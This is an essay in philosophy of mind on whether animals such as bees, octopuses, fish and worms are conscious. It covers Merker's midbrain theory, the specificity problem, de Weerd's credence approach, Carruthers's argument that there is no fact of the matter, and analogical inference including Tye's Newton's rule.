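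Much of that evidence concerns children with hydranencephaly, who are born with most of the cortex missing. Doctors commonly describe them as in a vegetative state. According to *Consciousness without cortex* (Aleman and Merker, 2014), this is largely because doctors assume that consciousness is impossible after so great a loss. In 1999 Alan Shewmon and colleagues published a study of such children in their own homes. With their families around them, the children interacted socially and seemed capable of joy and suffering, according to *Are children who are born without a cerebral cortex conscious?* (Andersson, 2020). Merker interviewed carers and analysed thousands of their emails. He concluded that the children turned towards stimuli, seemed to recognise objects and people, and responded with apparent emotion to those they recognised, such as siblings.

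These observations are a good reason to care for the children as if they were conscious, but they are weaker support for the theory. In a healthy child, conscious experience would normally be among the causes of such behaviour, and Merker infers that the same is true of these children. That is an argument from analogy, the kind of argument a theory was supposed to replace. The carers know the children better than anyone, but they are also the people most likely to see recognition in a smile. A philosophy blog post, *Phenomenal Consciousness without Cerebral Cortex?*, suggests looking at the children's sleep instead. If their sleep had phases that differed from each other in the way REM sleep (the phase in which people most often report vivid dreams) differs from other sleep, that would be evidence of experience. This test would not depend on interpreting facial expressions, but it would still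 rely on analogy, because the people who reported those dreams had a cortex.

Critics of Merker make two more specific objections. First, children with hydranencephaly have varying amounts of cortex left, and Watkins and Rees argued that whatever consciousness the children's behaviour reveals may depend on the remaining cortex. It would help to know whether children with less of it respond less. Second, patients with blindsight have intact midbrains but report seeing nothing, so if we believe their reports, a working midbrain is not enough for conscious vision.

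The objection from blindsight seems narrower than its proponents suggest. Blindsight patients hear, feel pain and see the rest of the visual field, so their condition shows at most that *visual* experience depends on the visual cortex. Klein and Barron (2025) propose in *Phenomenal interface theory* that the mammalian cortex feeds information to a more basic subcortical system, and that this information becomes conscious only when it enters that system. If so, damage to the visual cortex could remove the visual content of experience without removing the capacity for experience. They would still need to explain why the visual information that lets patients guess correctly is not conscious, especially if some of it reaches the midbrain by another route. Blindsight doesn't support the midbrain theory either, since most of these patients' cortex is intact.

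Barron and Klein also cited brain imaging of people waking from anaesthesia. Långsjö and colleagues (2012) found that midbrain structures were important when consciousness returned, and described the accompanying cortical activity as minimal. But Allen-Hermanson pointed out that this activity still involved the anterior cingulate cortex and its connections with frontal and parietal regions. The researchers took people to be conscious when they opened their eyes on command. Birch replies that unconscious people sometimes respond to simple commands, so opening one's eyes is only weak evidence of experience. Someone who is still waking up cannot settle the question by reporting what that moment was like.

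Few researchers outside this camp find the evidence convincing. *Neural Design Principles for Subjective Experience* says the consensus in neuroscience is that human experience requires the cortex, and rejects Merker's inference from the movements of rats without one. Even a mostly supportive commentary on the insect argument, which Jon Mallatt co-wrote, traces the argument's weaknesses to the controversial parts of Merker's theory. The human evidence is perhaps better than the harshest critics allow, because a child with hydranencephaly shares far more with a healthy child than a bee does, which makes the analogy between the two children more plausible. But a reader who accepts that analogy still needs a second one, between a midbrain and a central complex, to extend the conclusion to bees.

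Klein and Barron now call their earlier argument a "loose generalization" of Merker's claims. Their 2025 theory centres on a "phenomenal interface", a system that puts information from the senses, the state of the body and learned values into a common framework so that the animal can choose what to do. They begin by assuming that activity in some structure of this general kind suffices for consciousness. They compare themselves to the geneticist Thomas Hunt Morgan, who used the position of genes on chromosomes to explain why certain traits tend to be inherited together, without knowing how chromosomes carry heredity. The comparison is helpful but a little generous, because Morgan could count the white-eyed flies in each generation, while nobody can count which animals are conscious. Klein and Barron instead look for support in structural similarities between the interface and experience,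 such as a first-person perspective and the attractiveness or unpleasantness of things.

### The specificity problem

Shevlin (2021) raises a closely related difficulty in *Non‐human consciousness and the specificity problem*. Other species and artificial systems are unlikely to have exactly the human architecture, so a theorist has to decide how much human detail to include in the description of the mechanism. Stanislas Dehaene, for instance, has written both that "consciousness is just brain-wide information sharing" and that the capacity to report is a key feature of a conscious state. Many animals would count as conscious under the first, broader description, but perhaps none would under the second. More experiments on healthy adults will not show which description is right, because healthy adults fit both.

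Higher-order theories have the same problem. According to *The specificity problem* (2022), a blog post that summarises Shevlin's paper, an animal might represent its own mental states by distinguishing sensations it has caused from those the world has caused, by judging how confident it is in a belief, or by fully understanding what minds are. Any of these could count as self-representation, but many more species can probably do the first than the last.

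Midbrain theories face the same problem. Klein and Barron argue that any description of the phenomenal interface has to be abstract enough to include blind people, who act in the world without vision. A description that covers them will almost certainly cover other mammals, and Klein and Barron claim that the right one covers insects too. They exclude slime moulds, pea plants and room-cleaning robots. They also exclude the nematode worm, because its drives, such as hunger, seem to inhibit one another directly and never enter a common framework. This gives a reason for where they draw the line, but it depends on their assumption that the common framework is what matters. They also acknowledge that their theory is compatible with a range of positions, depending on how abstractly one describes the interface.

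Shevlin considers four responses. The *conservative* response requires a system to do everything that the mechanism does in humans. For a global workspace theorist, this might include reflective thought, deliberation, self-awareness and verbal report, in which case hardly any animal would count as conscious. Shevlin finds this implausible and poorly motivated, since no evidence shows that each of these is essential.

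The *liberal* describes the mechanism as generally as possible. According to the summary of Shevlin's paper, his counterexample is a network of computers that use the network time protocol to keep their clocks in agreement. The network shares information globally in a very simple way, yet most people would dismiss the idea that it is conscious. The post *Consciousness and the Overton Window of Science, Part 1* gives the less trivial example of Google DeepMind's Perceiver, a design for machine-learning systems that already has many features of a global workspace. The post treats jumping to the conclusion that such systems are conscious as a mistake.

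De Weerd thinks we should not reject either response by appealing to intuition. If a theory implied that a network of clocks was conscious, he argues, our disbelief would count against the theory, not the method of applying it. This seems only partly right, because the absurd result follows from the theory together with a choice about how much detail to include, and a defender of the theory can give up that choice. He objects more convincingly that the human evidence does not favour either level of detail, so conservatives and liberals have each simply picked one.

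An *incrementalist* avoids picking by treating consciousness as a matter of degree. An animal would then be conscious to the extent that it has what the theory describes. Many people find this hard to accept, because they think there either is something it is like to be a bee or there isn't. Even someone who accepts degrees of consciousness needs a scale to compare them. Suppose one animal's workspace feeds planning but not the understanding of other minds, and another's does the reverse. To say which animal is more conscious, the incrementalist has to decide which consumer system matters more, just as the scores of the invented animals depended on the weights.

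The fourth response, *rejectionism*, is Carruthers's position that the question about animals is ill-posed and has no factual answer. According to the blog, Shevlin rejects this view but admits he has no adequate reply to it. He prefers to use theories and behavioural evidence to correct each other.

### Spreading credence over several interpretations

De Weerd objects that Birch and Shevlin ask too much of the theory-heavy approach by assuming that its defenders must find the one right interpretation of their theory and then answer yes or no for each species. He suggests that a theorist should instead keep several interpretations, from the most general to the most detailed, turn each into a marker that researchers can look for, and say how probable consciousness is in a system that has the marker. In his example, someone who accepts global workspace theory might put the probability of consciousness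 at 0.9 for a system with something very close to the full human workspace, and at 0.2 for one with only a simple neuronal structure for sharing information.

Most disputed animals lie between those two cases. One way to assign them probabilities is to treat the interpretations as rival accounts of what consciousness requires and assume that exactly one is correct. The probability that an animal is conscious is then the total credence in the accounts whose requirements it meets. The following table uses invented credences for a theorist who takes global workspace theory for granted. Animal D can plan but does not understand other minds, and the reverse is true of animal E.

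| What consciousness requires | Credence | Animal D | Animal E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcast to any receivers | 0.20 | yes | yes |
| Broadcast that reaches planning | 0.35 | yes | no |
| Broadcast that reaches the understanding of other minds | 0.25 | no | yes |
| Broadcast to the full human set, including verbal report | 0.20 | no | no |
| **Probability of consciousness** | | **0.55** | **0.45** |

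Some comparisons hold whatever the credences. An animal with broadcast but neither ability, which gets 0.20 here, can never score higher than D or E, and an animal with broadcast and both abilities, which gets 0.80, can never score lower. This agrees with de Weerd's rule that a marker closer to the full human mechanism should usually count for more. The rule doesn't rank D against E, because each has an ability the other lacks. D scores higher only because the theorist put more credence on planning. If she swapped the credences of 0.35 and 0.25, E would lead by the same margin.

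If she tries to stay neutral by giving the four requirements 0.25 each, D and E tie at 0.50. But if she then counts planning for the next few seconds and planning for tomorrow as separate requirements, there are five at 0.20 each. D scores 0.60 if it can do both kinds of planning, and E scores 0.40. The result depends on how she divides up the interpretations, just as the invented scores earlier depended on how the mind was divided into subsystems.

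So the credences do rank the systems, and that ranking did not come from global workspace theory. They can still be useful, because a credence, unlike a weight, expresses how likely a given requirement is to be right rather than how important a system is. Someone who writes down 0.35 is admitting that she does not know. If every credence that informed people were willing to defend gave animal D a probability of at least 0.3, a legislator might need nothing more. But she could not cite the difference between 0.55 and 0.45 as a finding about D and E.

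De Weerd has a fair answer to the charge that theories are useless for animals, but it still faces Birch's trade-off. No animal fully has the markers that strongly indicate consciousness, and the markers that animals do have give only a low probability of it. Those low probabilities also need a defence. The nematode's 302 neurons presumably include some simple structure for sharing information, so on de Weerd's illustrative figure it would have a one in five chance of being conscious. He could reduce the figure to one in a thousand, but the only obvious reason to do so is that one in five seems too high for a worm.

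All these figures also assume that the theory is true. If the theorist is only 40% confident in global workspace theory, it contributes 0.22 to the probability that animal D is conscious (0.4 × 0.55). She divides the other 60% among rival theories, so the total could be anywhere from 0.22, if they all imply that D is not conscious, to 0.82, if they all imply that it is. De Weerd accepts that confidence in every current theory should perhaps be very low, and that in the worst case it is too early to apply any of them to animals. He hopes that several theories might at least imply the same answer about a species.

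The proposal's main strength is that evidence could change the credences. De Weerd mentions brain-injured patients who can still report, and suggests that behavioural tests of animals could help too. He also mentions *no-report paradigms*, in which experimenters track conscious perception through eye movements, brain imaging or bodily responses without asking for a report. If researchers could decode conscious contents in an animal that lacks the full human mechanism, the more general interpretations would become more credible. But to know that those contents were conscious, they would have to assume that the signal means the same in the animal as in humans. The patients provide firmer evidence, and in the example they could shift credence away from planning or from understanding other minds. They could do much less to change the 0.20 credence in the full human set, because any patient who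 reports being conscious still has the capacity to report.

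## Is there a fact to find if nothing ranks the systems?

The probabilities for animals D and E assumed that exactly one of the four accounts of what consciousness requires is correct. Peter Carruthers would reject that assumption. He once defended a higher-order theory, and he now thinks global workspace theory correctly explains consciousness in humans. But he thinks there is no fact of the matter about whether other animals are conscious. In his view, "the salmon is conscious" is neither true nor false, so a theorist who gives it a probability of 0.55 has not estimated anything.

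### Carruthers's argument

Carruthers's main argument has five steps. He sets it out in *The Negative Semantic Argument*, one of several Brains Blog posts about his 2019 book *Human and Animal Minds*.

1. Consciousness is all-or-nothing. A mental state is either conscious or not.
2. Consciousness is globally broadcast nonconceptual content, and nothing more.
3. Broadcast is all-or-nothing within humans, but across species its architecture varies by degrees, along many dimensions that cut across one another.
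4. Nothing in our concept of consciousness fixes how much resemblance to human broadcast is enough.
5. Any boundary between conscious and unconscious animals is therefore a stipulation, not a discovery.

The first step allows for drowsiness and blurred vision. A patient going under anaesthetic is only partly awake and may hear nothing but a mumble of voices, but Carruthers says it is still definitely like something to hear a mumble.

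*Nonconceptual content*, in the second step, is the detail in a perception that the perceiver's concepts don't capture. Someone comparing paint samples can see that two reds differ without having any concept of either shade beyond "this one". Such content isn't enough for consciousness, because unconscious perceptions of masked images have it, as do the unconscious visual signals that guide a reaching hand. Carruthers therefore adds a causal role, requiring that the content be available to systems for reporting, reflecting and thinking about one's own mind. "Nothing more" rules out *qualia* in the sense of irreducible properties that give experiences their feel.

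For the third step, Carruthers relies on evidence that human brain activity either crosses a threshold and spreads widely ("global ignition") or fails to. Other species have different systems to receive the broadcast. The lecture slides *The problem of animal consciousness* (Carruthers, 2017) divide the executive systems alone into many functions, including selecting and inhibiting actions, directing attention, searching memory and modulating emotion. One species may be closer to us in inhibiting actions and another in searching memory.

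The fourth step concerns how people acquire the concept of consciousness. Each of us attends to an experience and thinks of it as "this", which doesn't determine whether the concept applies to a creature with half of our consumer systems. Carruthers thinks that if we knew everything about how a honey bee's mind works and exactly how it differs from ours, calling the bee conscious would add only a label.

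### The midpoint rule

Carruthers considers a way to draw the boundary that looks less arbitrary. Perhaps an animal's state is conscious if it is more similar to human global broadcast than to the many unconscious processes psychologists know of in humans, such as habits, sleepwalking and the visual control of movement. The boundary would be somewhat vague, but nobody would have to choose where it lies.

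Carruthers compares this to defining red as any shade more similar to central red than to central yellow. The definition works fairly well for shades of orange, which lie between the two. But if blue replaces yellow in the definition, any shade closer to red than to blue counts as red, and that arguably includes yellow. The rule assigns a shade to the nearer standard even when the shade is unlike both. Carruthers suspects that some animal states likewise have no close counterpart among our conscious or unconscious states.

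Even the version with yellow works only because we can already order shades by similarity without first deciding where red ends. We have no agreed similarity ordering for minds, and Morreau's argument suggests that the separate respects of similarity will not give us one. Suppose researchers score a bee's visual state from 0 to 1 on how many consumer systems it reaches and how long it persists. Human broadcast scores 1 on both, masked perception scores 0 on both, and the bee's state scores 0.3 for reach and 0.6 for persistence. With equal weights, the bee's state is 0.55 away from human broadcast and 0.45 away from masked perception, so the rule classifies it as unconscious. If persistence gets more than two thirds of the weight, the rule classifies the same state as conscious. The weights have to be chosen before the rule can classify anything, so the rule cannot determine them.

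According to Dylan Black's paper *The global workspace theory, the phenomenal concept strategy*, Carruthers concedes that scientists might be justified in calling an animal conscious if it qualified on "any reasonable way of weighting" the components. He thinks very few animals would, and perhaps none besides humans. But he has to explain what makes a weighting reasonable. Chimpanzees don't qualify if verbal report gets all the weight. If that weighting is unreasonable, something must constrain the weights, and it is not obvious why that constraint should exclude so few weightings.

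### Does the monkey have states like this?

Carruthers's second argument, in *The Positive Semantic Argument* on The Brains Blog, concerns what would make it true that a monkey has states like *this*. The word "this" expresses a *phenomenal concept*, a concept people apply directly to their own experience without describing what causes it or what it does.

Carruthers gives the analogy of a person moving to a new city who exclaims, "This is the sort of neighbourhood where we should live!" She may be unable to say what makes it that sort. He suggests that a second neighbourhood is of the same sort if someone with her dispositions to judge would say so on seeing it. Similarly, a monkey has states like this if my dispositions to apply the concept, placed in the monkey's mind, would lead to the judgement that some of its states are like this. But a mind with those dispositions could think about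 its own perceptions, which Carruthers thinks a real monkey cannot do. The test would examine a different creature, so he concludes that the question has no answer for the monkey. Other mature humans already have the dispositions, so for them the answer is yes.

In *Human and Animal Minds*, a review of the book, Simon applies the test to a goldfish. The most similar possible fish that could judge whether it had experiences would have a human-like workspace and would correctly judge that it did. The real goldfish would then pass the test no matter what was going on inside it, which seems much too easy. The test also does not determine whether a particular state of the goldfish is conscious, because that state might enter the workspace in one imagined fish but not in another that is just as similar to the real one.

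Testing the monkey would change it, whereas the newcomer can inspect a second neighbourhood without changing it. That makes the test a bad one for monkeys, but it doesn't show that there is nothing to find out. Switching on a lamp is a bad test of whether a room is dark, but the room is still either dark or not. Carruthers would presumably answer that "dark" has a meaning independent of the lamp test, whereas only our dispositions to judge determine what "this" applies to. Both of his arguments therefore depend on a view about how phenomenal concepts refer.

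### Could consciousness be a natural kind?

Another view is that the word "consciousness" works like "water". People used "water" for whatever substance was in rivers and rain, long before chemists discovered that it was H₂O. They didn't have to decide in advance whether some other clear liquid counted. If this view is right, biologists could discover which animals are conscious.

According to Simon, Carruthers considers two candidates for such a kind. One is the function of giving the mind a virtual "center", a single set of representations around which many subsystems coordinate. The other, narrower candidate is the attention-like networks that perform this function. Neither has a perfectly sharp boundary, but many animals would definitely be conscious under either one. Birch's core broadcast mechanism would be a similar kind, and he thinks Carruthers dismisses that possibility too early.

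The first of Carruthers's two objections to these candidates is that they do not explain why consciousness seems so puzzling. People can imagine *zombies*, beings physically identical to us but without experience, and he thinks a theory has to explain why. His explanation is that broadcast content reaches systems for higher-order thought, which can form concepts of experience with no logical connection to physical concepts. An animal without such systems could not be puzzled in this way, but that is not obviously a reason to doubt that it feels pain. Black adds that scientists rarely try to explain the puzzle and instead look for the brain processes that accompany experience. Leading workspace theorists such as Baars and Dehaene also think that other animals have a workspace.

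Carruthers's other objection is that people who think about "this" feeling do not intend to refer to a hidden natural kind. Simon replies that they may refer to one anyway. On a view called *reference magnetism*, a concept can refer to the most natural of several candidates, even if its users' dispositions fit them all equally well. The kind might be a centring network, or a recurrent loop involved in short-term memory. We might not know which, but there would still be a fact about it. Simon's reply requires one candidate to be more natural than its rivals. If two were equally natural and occurred in different animals, the indeterminacy would return.

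Barcellos (2025), in *Why We Must Care About Animal Consciousness*, questions the appeal to intentions itself and reports a dilemma from Birch. Someone who thinks "this hurts" intends to refer to how it feels, not to globally broadcast content. If intentions fix reference, the concept seems to refer to felt qualities of the kind Carruthers rejects. If they don't, he can't rule out natural kinds by saying that nobody intends to refer to them. Carruthers might reply that dispositions to judge fix reference, as he says in some passages, since a person can reliably respond to broadcast content without knowing what it is. Barcellos finds Carruthers's texts ambiguous on this point.

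Barcellos adds that people's dispositions may vary too, and that a panpsychist and a dualist would say different things about what they mean by "this". The second point seems weaker, because two people can disagree about what water is made of and still be talking about the same stuff.

### All-or-nothing, but without an answer

Carruthers's first step draws on the common intuition that experience is either present or absent. Most people also find it intuitive that there is always a fact about whether it is present. In *Global workspace theory and animal consciousness*, Birch accuses Carruthers of a double standard for keeping the first intuition whatever science discovers while expecting science to overturn the second. Birch thinks we are more likely to accept that consciousness comes in degrees than that there are no facts about consciousness beyond healthy human adults.

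The charge seems fair, but accepting degrees would not fully answer Carruthers. He already grants in his slides that global broadcast may come in degrees across species, even if our concept of consciousness does not. He objects that there is no single scale for researchers to discover, and asks what would fix the zero point of such a scale. Dominance would still rank some pairs of species, but we couldn't tell from the ranking whether the lower-ranked one was conscious at all.

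Simon finds a tension in the first step. Carruthers applies it to humans generally, but he also accepts that there is sometimes no fact about whether infants are conscious. If infants' consciousness is all-or-nothing despite this, rival theorists can say the same about their own unclear cases. Simon suggests restricting the claim to beings who are determinately conscious, so that each of their states is either definitely conscious or definitely not. This removes the tension, but infants and goldfish then fall outside the claim, so Carruthers can no longer use it to deny that they are conscious to some degree.

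Barcellos tries to derive a contradiction from the second step. If consciousness consists of representational content, and representation comes in degrees, then consciousness must too. He borrows Michael Tye's example of the word "meat", which once meant anything edible and gradually came to mean flesh. At some point it was unclear which it meant. This shows that it can be unclear *what* something represents. But an experience can be borderline between red and orange and still be definitely conscious, so Barcellos also needs cases in which it is unclear *whether* a state represents anything, or whether it is broadcast. Simon's remark that even a neural step looks gradual on a fine enough timescale comes closer to supplying such a case.

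### Infants and other adults

A reader on The Brains Blog pointed out that we tend to regard people with brain damage who cannot understand language or introspect as conscious. Carruthers accepted that his conclusion extends to some of these patients, and to infants and young children. He answered that intuitions carry no weight here without a successful theory of what phenomenal concepts pick out, and that they vary widely anyway, with some people even attributing consciousness to plants.

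Black thinks the argument proves too much. Adults also differ from one another in their cognitive abilities, and presumably in the systems that receive broadcasts. He argues that if nothing ranks the similarities between my mind and a crow's, nothing ranks those between my mind and yours either. I could know that I was conscious, but there would be no fact about whether anyone whose mind was organised differently was conscious.

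Carruthers can reasonably answer that two ordinary adults should count as similar on any weighting worth considering, because the differences between them are small and both can think about their own experiences. His test for "states like this" gives the same result. Black expects him to appeal to testimony as well, and objects that scientists would also have to be able to use testimony to identify which humans are not conscious. This requirement is too strong, because researchers can use masking experiments to compare conscious and unconscious states in the same person without finding an unconscious human.

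Children are a harder case for Carruthers. A child acquires the ability to think about her own experiences gradually, so at some stage "she is in pain" must change from having no truth value to being true. She might cry and pull her hand from a hot stove in the same way before and after. Carruthers can say that every psychological fact about her is still there to discover, including how strongly she wants the pain to stop. But most parents would think he had left out the fact they cared about most. Black raises a similar problem for medicine. Dehaene thinks a critical test of any theory is whether it can help distinguish patients in a vegetative state from those who are minimally conscious. If there is no fact about whether some of these patients are conscious, no theory could pass that test for them.

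### Why believing in qualia does not help much

Someone who believes in irreducible qualia can reject the second step, and the argument then fails. If qualia accompany global broadcast in humans, then a bee's partial broadcast either has qualia or doesn't, however many ways there are to weigh its similarity to ours. Carruthers accepts that whether it has them would be a substantive question if such qualia existed.

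Someone who believes in qualia thinks there is a fact about whether bees have them, but that fact is hard to discover. A complete description of the bee's nervous system would not settle the question, since on this view the physical facts could be the same without qualia. Human reports don't reveal whether we also have qualia when information is broadcast to only half of our consumer systems. The believer therefore has the same table of similarities as Carruthers, but also thinks that one way of reading it is correct. Some laws may connect qualia with physical processes, but she would have to extrapolate from humans to discover how those laws apply to bees.

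Eric Thomson, commenting on the blog, argued that an unknowable fact is still a fact. If cats are conscious, that remains true even if we can't find out about their experience. Carruthers replied that his theory describes all the properties there are, so there is nothing left for us to be ignorant of. Thomson's objection therefore works only if Carruthers is wrong about the second step. Believers in qualia think he is, as do materialists who identify consciousness with a natural kind.

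### Function or neurons?

Birch (2022) explores a related indeterminacy in *Materialism and the Moral Status of Animals*. He considers *type-B materialism*, the view that experiences are physical states even though nobody can deduce facts about experience from physical facts by reasoning alone. Carruthers and David Papineau each hold a version of this view, and Birch develops Papineau's argument.

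Let F be the function that distinguishes conscious from unconscious states in humans, such as entry to the workspace, and let N be the neural mechanism that performs it. In humans F and N always occur together, so every state that I call conscious has both. Other species may perform F without N. Birch thinks N probably involves the neocortex, which only mammals have, while birds, fish and octopuses may perform F with quite different neurons. If "conscious" refers to F, an octopus may well be conscious, but if it refers to N, the octopus is not. According to Papineau, nothing in our concept of consciousness or our use of it determines which one it refers to. Carruthers raises a different problem, that F itself can be described in more or less detail.

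Nicholas Shea has proposed that a concept refers to whatever property explains why predictions that use it succeed. Suppose the newcomer predicts that litter will soon disappear from "that sort of neighbourhood", and she is usually right. If the neighbourhoods she has in mind are both prosperous and low in gun ownership, but only their prosperity explains the clean streets, her phrase refers to prosperity. One successful prediction about consciousness is that people tend to remember what they perceived consciously and rarely remember what they perceived unconsciously. Birch doubts that Shea's proposal can separate F from N, because scientists can explain the link to memory equally well in terms of functions or neurons. He thinks it may work better against Carruthers. The relevant description of the workspace would contain just enough detail to explain how consciousness is connected with memory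 and imagination. Researchers might then discover that some of the human consumer systems are irrelevant, without having to stipulate a boundary.

Birch contrasts this radical indeterminacy with a milder kind that arises because brains evolved gradually. Some animals in the past must have had something between a neocortex and its precursor, but few if any living species need be borderline cases of this kind. The choice between F and N, by contrast, could affect nearly every animal that is not a mammal.

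If there is no fact about whether a being is conscious, that could also affect what we owe it. Birch thinks a being's interests deserve higher moral priority if it consciously experiences their frustration or satisfaction than if it only behaves as though it does. Crook's octopuses presumably represented the chamber they avoided as bad in some way. If there is no fact about whether they felt anything, there is also no fact about whether their interests deserve that higher priority.

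People who keep octopuses still have to decide how to treat them. Birch considers letting each person choose whether to treat the indeterminate cases as conscious, as long as she stays consistent. One arbitrary choice would govern how she treated birds, fish, insects and perhaps robots for the rest of her life. Another rule would treat all of these animals as conscious whenever they might suffer. If she could save only one of two animals from torture, one definitely conscious and one indeterminate, this rule would give her no reason to choose the first. She could give definitely conscious animals extra weight, but she would then be favouring them because their neurons are like ours. Birch imagines a species of bird that evolves ethical thought and, by the same reasoning, is entitled to discount human suffering because we lack the avian version of N. He does not treat these results as evidence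 against type-B materialism, since a bleak conclusion may still be true.

Carruthers avoids much of this by denying that morality has to depend on consciousness. Simon reports that Carruthers offers other accounts of why an animal's pain could matter. One is that pain frustrates the animal's preferences, which researchers can identify by their role in the animal's mind. Carruthers does not claim to refute people who think that only felt pain is bad. On their view, there would sometimes be no fact about whether injecting an octopus with acid had done it any harm that matters.

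## What makes a resemblance evidence of consciousness?

Inferring an animal's consciousness from its resemblance to humans makes sense only if there is a fact to infer, which Carruthers denies. Mckilliam, in *Do Mechanisms Matter for Inferences About Consciousness?*, explicitly assumes there is, and compares conscious things with living things. Viruses are hard to classify, but the difference between living and non-living things doesn't depend on how people use the word "life", whereas cool people decide what counts as cool. If consciousness is like life in this respect, some resemblances between humans and animals may be evidence of it, but others clearly are not. For example, humans and octopuses both eat crab, but that isn't evidence about whether an octopus feels anything.

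### Two arguments for other minds

Philosophers have traditionally given two arguments for believing in other minds, and have often treated them as rivals. Negro and Mudrik, in *Extrapolating other consciousnesses*, set out both in a form that applies to animals. The *argument from analogy* goes roughly like this:

1. In adult humans, certain observable features reliably accompany consciousness.
2. An animal has certain observable features.
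3. The animal's features are similar to the human ones.
4. So the animal is probably conscious.

The *inference to the best explanation* starts from the animal alone:

1. An animal has certain observable features.
2. If the animal were conscious, that would explain these features.
3. No other hypothesis explains them as well.
4. So the animal is probably conscious.

People use the second form when they see a wet street in the morning and conclude that it rained. They didn't see the rain, but it explains the wet street better than the alternatives do. When the second form is used to argue for consciousness, its premises don't mention humans, but it is hard to see how anyone could defend the second premise without mentioning them.

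### Connecting the shared feature with the projected one

Bad arguments from analogy are easy to make. In 1785 Thomas Reid thought it "not unreasonable" to conclude that the other planets might be inhabited, because they orbit the sun and are lit by it, as the Earth is, and several have moons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) uses this as an example of very weak support. John Stuart Mill thought that every resemblance makes the conclusion more probable unless we know it to be irrelevant. But if Watanabe is right that any two things share as many properties as any other two, Mill's principle is little use until someone says which properties are irrelevant.

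In the 1960s the philosopher of science Mary Hesse proposed a stricter test. She set out an analogy as a table with two columns, one for the source and one for the target. *Horizontal* relations are similarities between the columns, such as Earth and Mars both having moons. *Vertical* relations hold within a column, such as a possible connection between having a moon and supporting life. *Analogical Reasoning and Plausibility in the Sciences*, a dissertation, says Hesse required that the known similarities be causally related to the projected one in the source, and that there be no compelling reason to deny such a relation in the target. Sunlight passes the first part of this test, since life on Earth depends on it. The connection between life and moons is much less obvious. Paul Bartha, who wrote the encyclopedia entry, also requires a vertical connection but allows it to be non-causal,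 such as a proof in mathematics.

A case from pharmacology shows why the connection between an observed similarity and an inferred one matters. In 1934 Schaumann was testing drugs for their effect on spasms when he noticed that meperidine made mice curl their tails into an S. Only morphine, which has a similar chemical structure, was known to do that. He guessed that meperidine might also share morphine's narcotic effects, and later tests showed that it was an effective painkiller. The curled tail was good evidence of pain relief because both effects presumably came from the same action of the drug.

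Schaumann's successors could check his guess by giving the drug to people. Nobody can check in this way whether an animal is conscious, so inferring that it is resembles an inference in archaeology. Ancient Moche pots from the Peruvian Andes have odd marks on their necks. Potters in Peru today use similar marks to identify their own pots when they share a kiln, which suggests that the Moche marks also indicated ownership. The analogy is persuasive because we know what the modern marks are for and can see why a Moche potter might have had the same need.

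Nobody has turned this standard into a general rule. In *The Material Theory of Induction*, John Norton says that philosophers have responded to the failures of simple analogy with more and more elaborate schemas, but none has been elaborate enough. Bartha (2020) agrees that there is no universal formal schema for reasoning by analogy. Whether an analogy is good depends on facts about its subject. For animal pain, the most important fact would be whatever connects pain with behaviour in humans.

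### Same effect, same cause

A *theory-neutral* approach, in Birch's terminology, tries to settle which animals are conscious without relying on any theory of consciousness. His main example is Michael Tye's book *Tense Bees and Shell-Shocked Crabs*. Tye has his own theory but deliberately leaves it out and relies on what he calls Newton's rule, that we should assign the same causes to the same effects as far as possible. If humans react to harmful stimuli in a certain way because the stimuli hurt, and a crab reacts in the same way, we are entitled to infer that the stimuli hurt the crab too. The exception is when we have a *defeater*, which here means a reason to think that the crab's behaviour has a different kind of cause.

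In a review that shares the title of Tye's book, *Tense Bees and Shell-Shocked Crabs*, Klein explains that Newton's rule makes it rational to prefer the hypothesis that the animal has the experience to the hypothesis that it doesn't. That may fall short of a reason to believe that the animal has it. Klein dislikes Morgan's Canon, but complains that Tye ignores it, since it is influential and points the other way. Under this rule, named after the ethologist C. Lloyd Morgan, an animal's behaviour shouldn't be explained by a higher psychological process if a lower one will do. Someone who accepts the Canon will want a reason to attribute pain, whereas Tye wants a reason not to, and Newton's rule can't settle who has the burden of proof.

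Deciding what counts as the same effect is also difficult. Tye (2016) discusses an experiment in which Melissa Bateson, Geraldine Wright and colleagues shook honeybees. The shaken bees became more likely to react to an ambiguous smell as if it predicted something unpleasant, much as anxious people expect the worst. Tye argues that if the shaking made the bees anxious, they felt anxious, because being anxious at a particular moment is a feeling. That may be true, but the argument then depends on whether the bees were anxious. The experiment showed that they were in a state that biases their judgement as anxiety does. It did not show that this state is anxiety in the sense that involves a feeling, which is the point in question.

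Klein also notes that morphine makes bees and crabs respond less to harmful stimuli, which might mean that it relieves their pain or only that it sedates them. Klein points out that insects have no incentive to preserve a badly damaged limb, because chitin does not regrow. So when an insect tears off a limb to escape from a trap, this may not be evidence that injury doesn't hurt it. Tye thinks that we can describe behaviour neutrally enough to compare animals with very different bodies, but Klein is less sure.

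### Learned avoidance in a spinal cord and a worm

Newton's rule depends heavily on defeaters. Disconnected rat spinal cords and nematode worms learn to avoid things, as humans do. Pain often causes this learning in humans, so without a defeater, the rule implies that the cords and worms feel pain too.

People with a completely severed spinal cord say they feel nothing when someone pinches a leg below the injury, even if the leg jerks away. Strictly speaking, this shows only that the person talking feels no pain, although it seems to defeat the case for experience in the cord. If the lower part of the cord had an experience of its own, it could not report it. Hardly anyone takes this possibility seriously, but that is because of their beliefs about which kinds of system can have experiences, not because of anything the patient said.

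The worm is harder to exclude, because no human has only 302 neurons, so there are no reports to consult. Tye could reply that the worm is too simple, but he would need to say in what respect. He excludes plants and protozoa because he thinks they are not complex enough to behave flexibly. Klein doubts that plants are conscious, but he notes that people make similar claims about insects, and he points to recent evidence of something like associative learning in plants.

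Some defeaters require no theory of consciousness. In Tye's example, if a creature that seemed to be in pain turned out to be a marionette, everyone would stop attributing pain to it. Birch's objection concerns the contested cases. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Michael Tye, August 24, 2016* (2016) gives the lack of a neocortex in fish as a potential defeater. In the book, Tye argues that it is not a defeater, relying on Merker's evidence from children born without most of their cortex. According to Birch, Tye seems to assume that lacking a structure is not a defeater if humans who lack it are still conscious. Good evidence about such humans would be enough to support a theory-heavy approach. Anyone who doubts Merker's evidence will also doubt Tye's conclusion about fish.

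Bees and crabs are a harder case, because they lack the whole plan of a vertebrate brain and no human does. Birch concludes that theory is unavoidable. He adds that a theory of defeaters would in one sense have to be more ambitious than global workspace theory, because it must say what is necessary for consciousness, while a workspace theorist need only say what is sufficient. Birch also says that no defeaters are common to all theories. Integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to how far a system's parts work as a unified whole, implies that even some very simple non-living systems are conscious.

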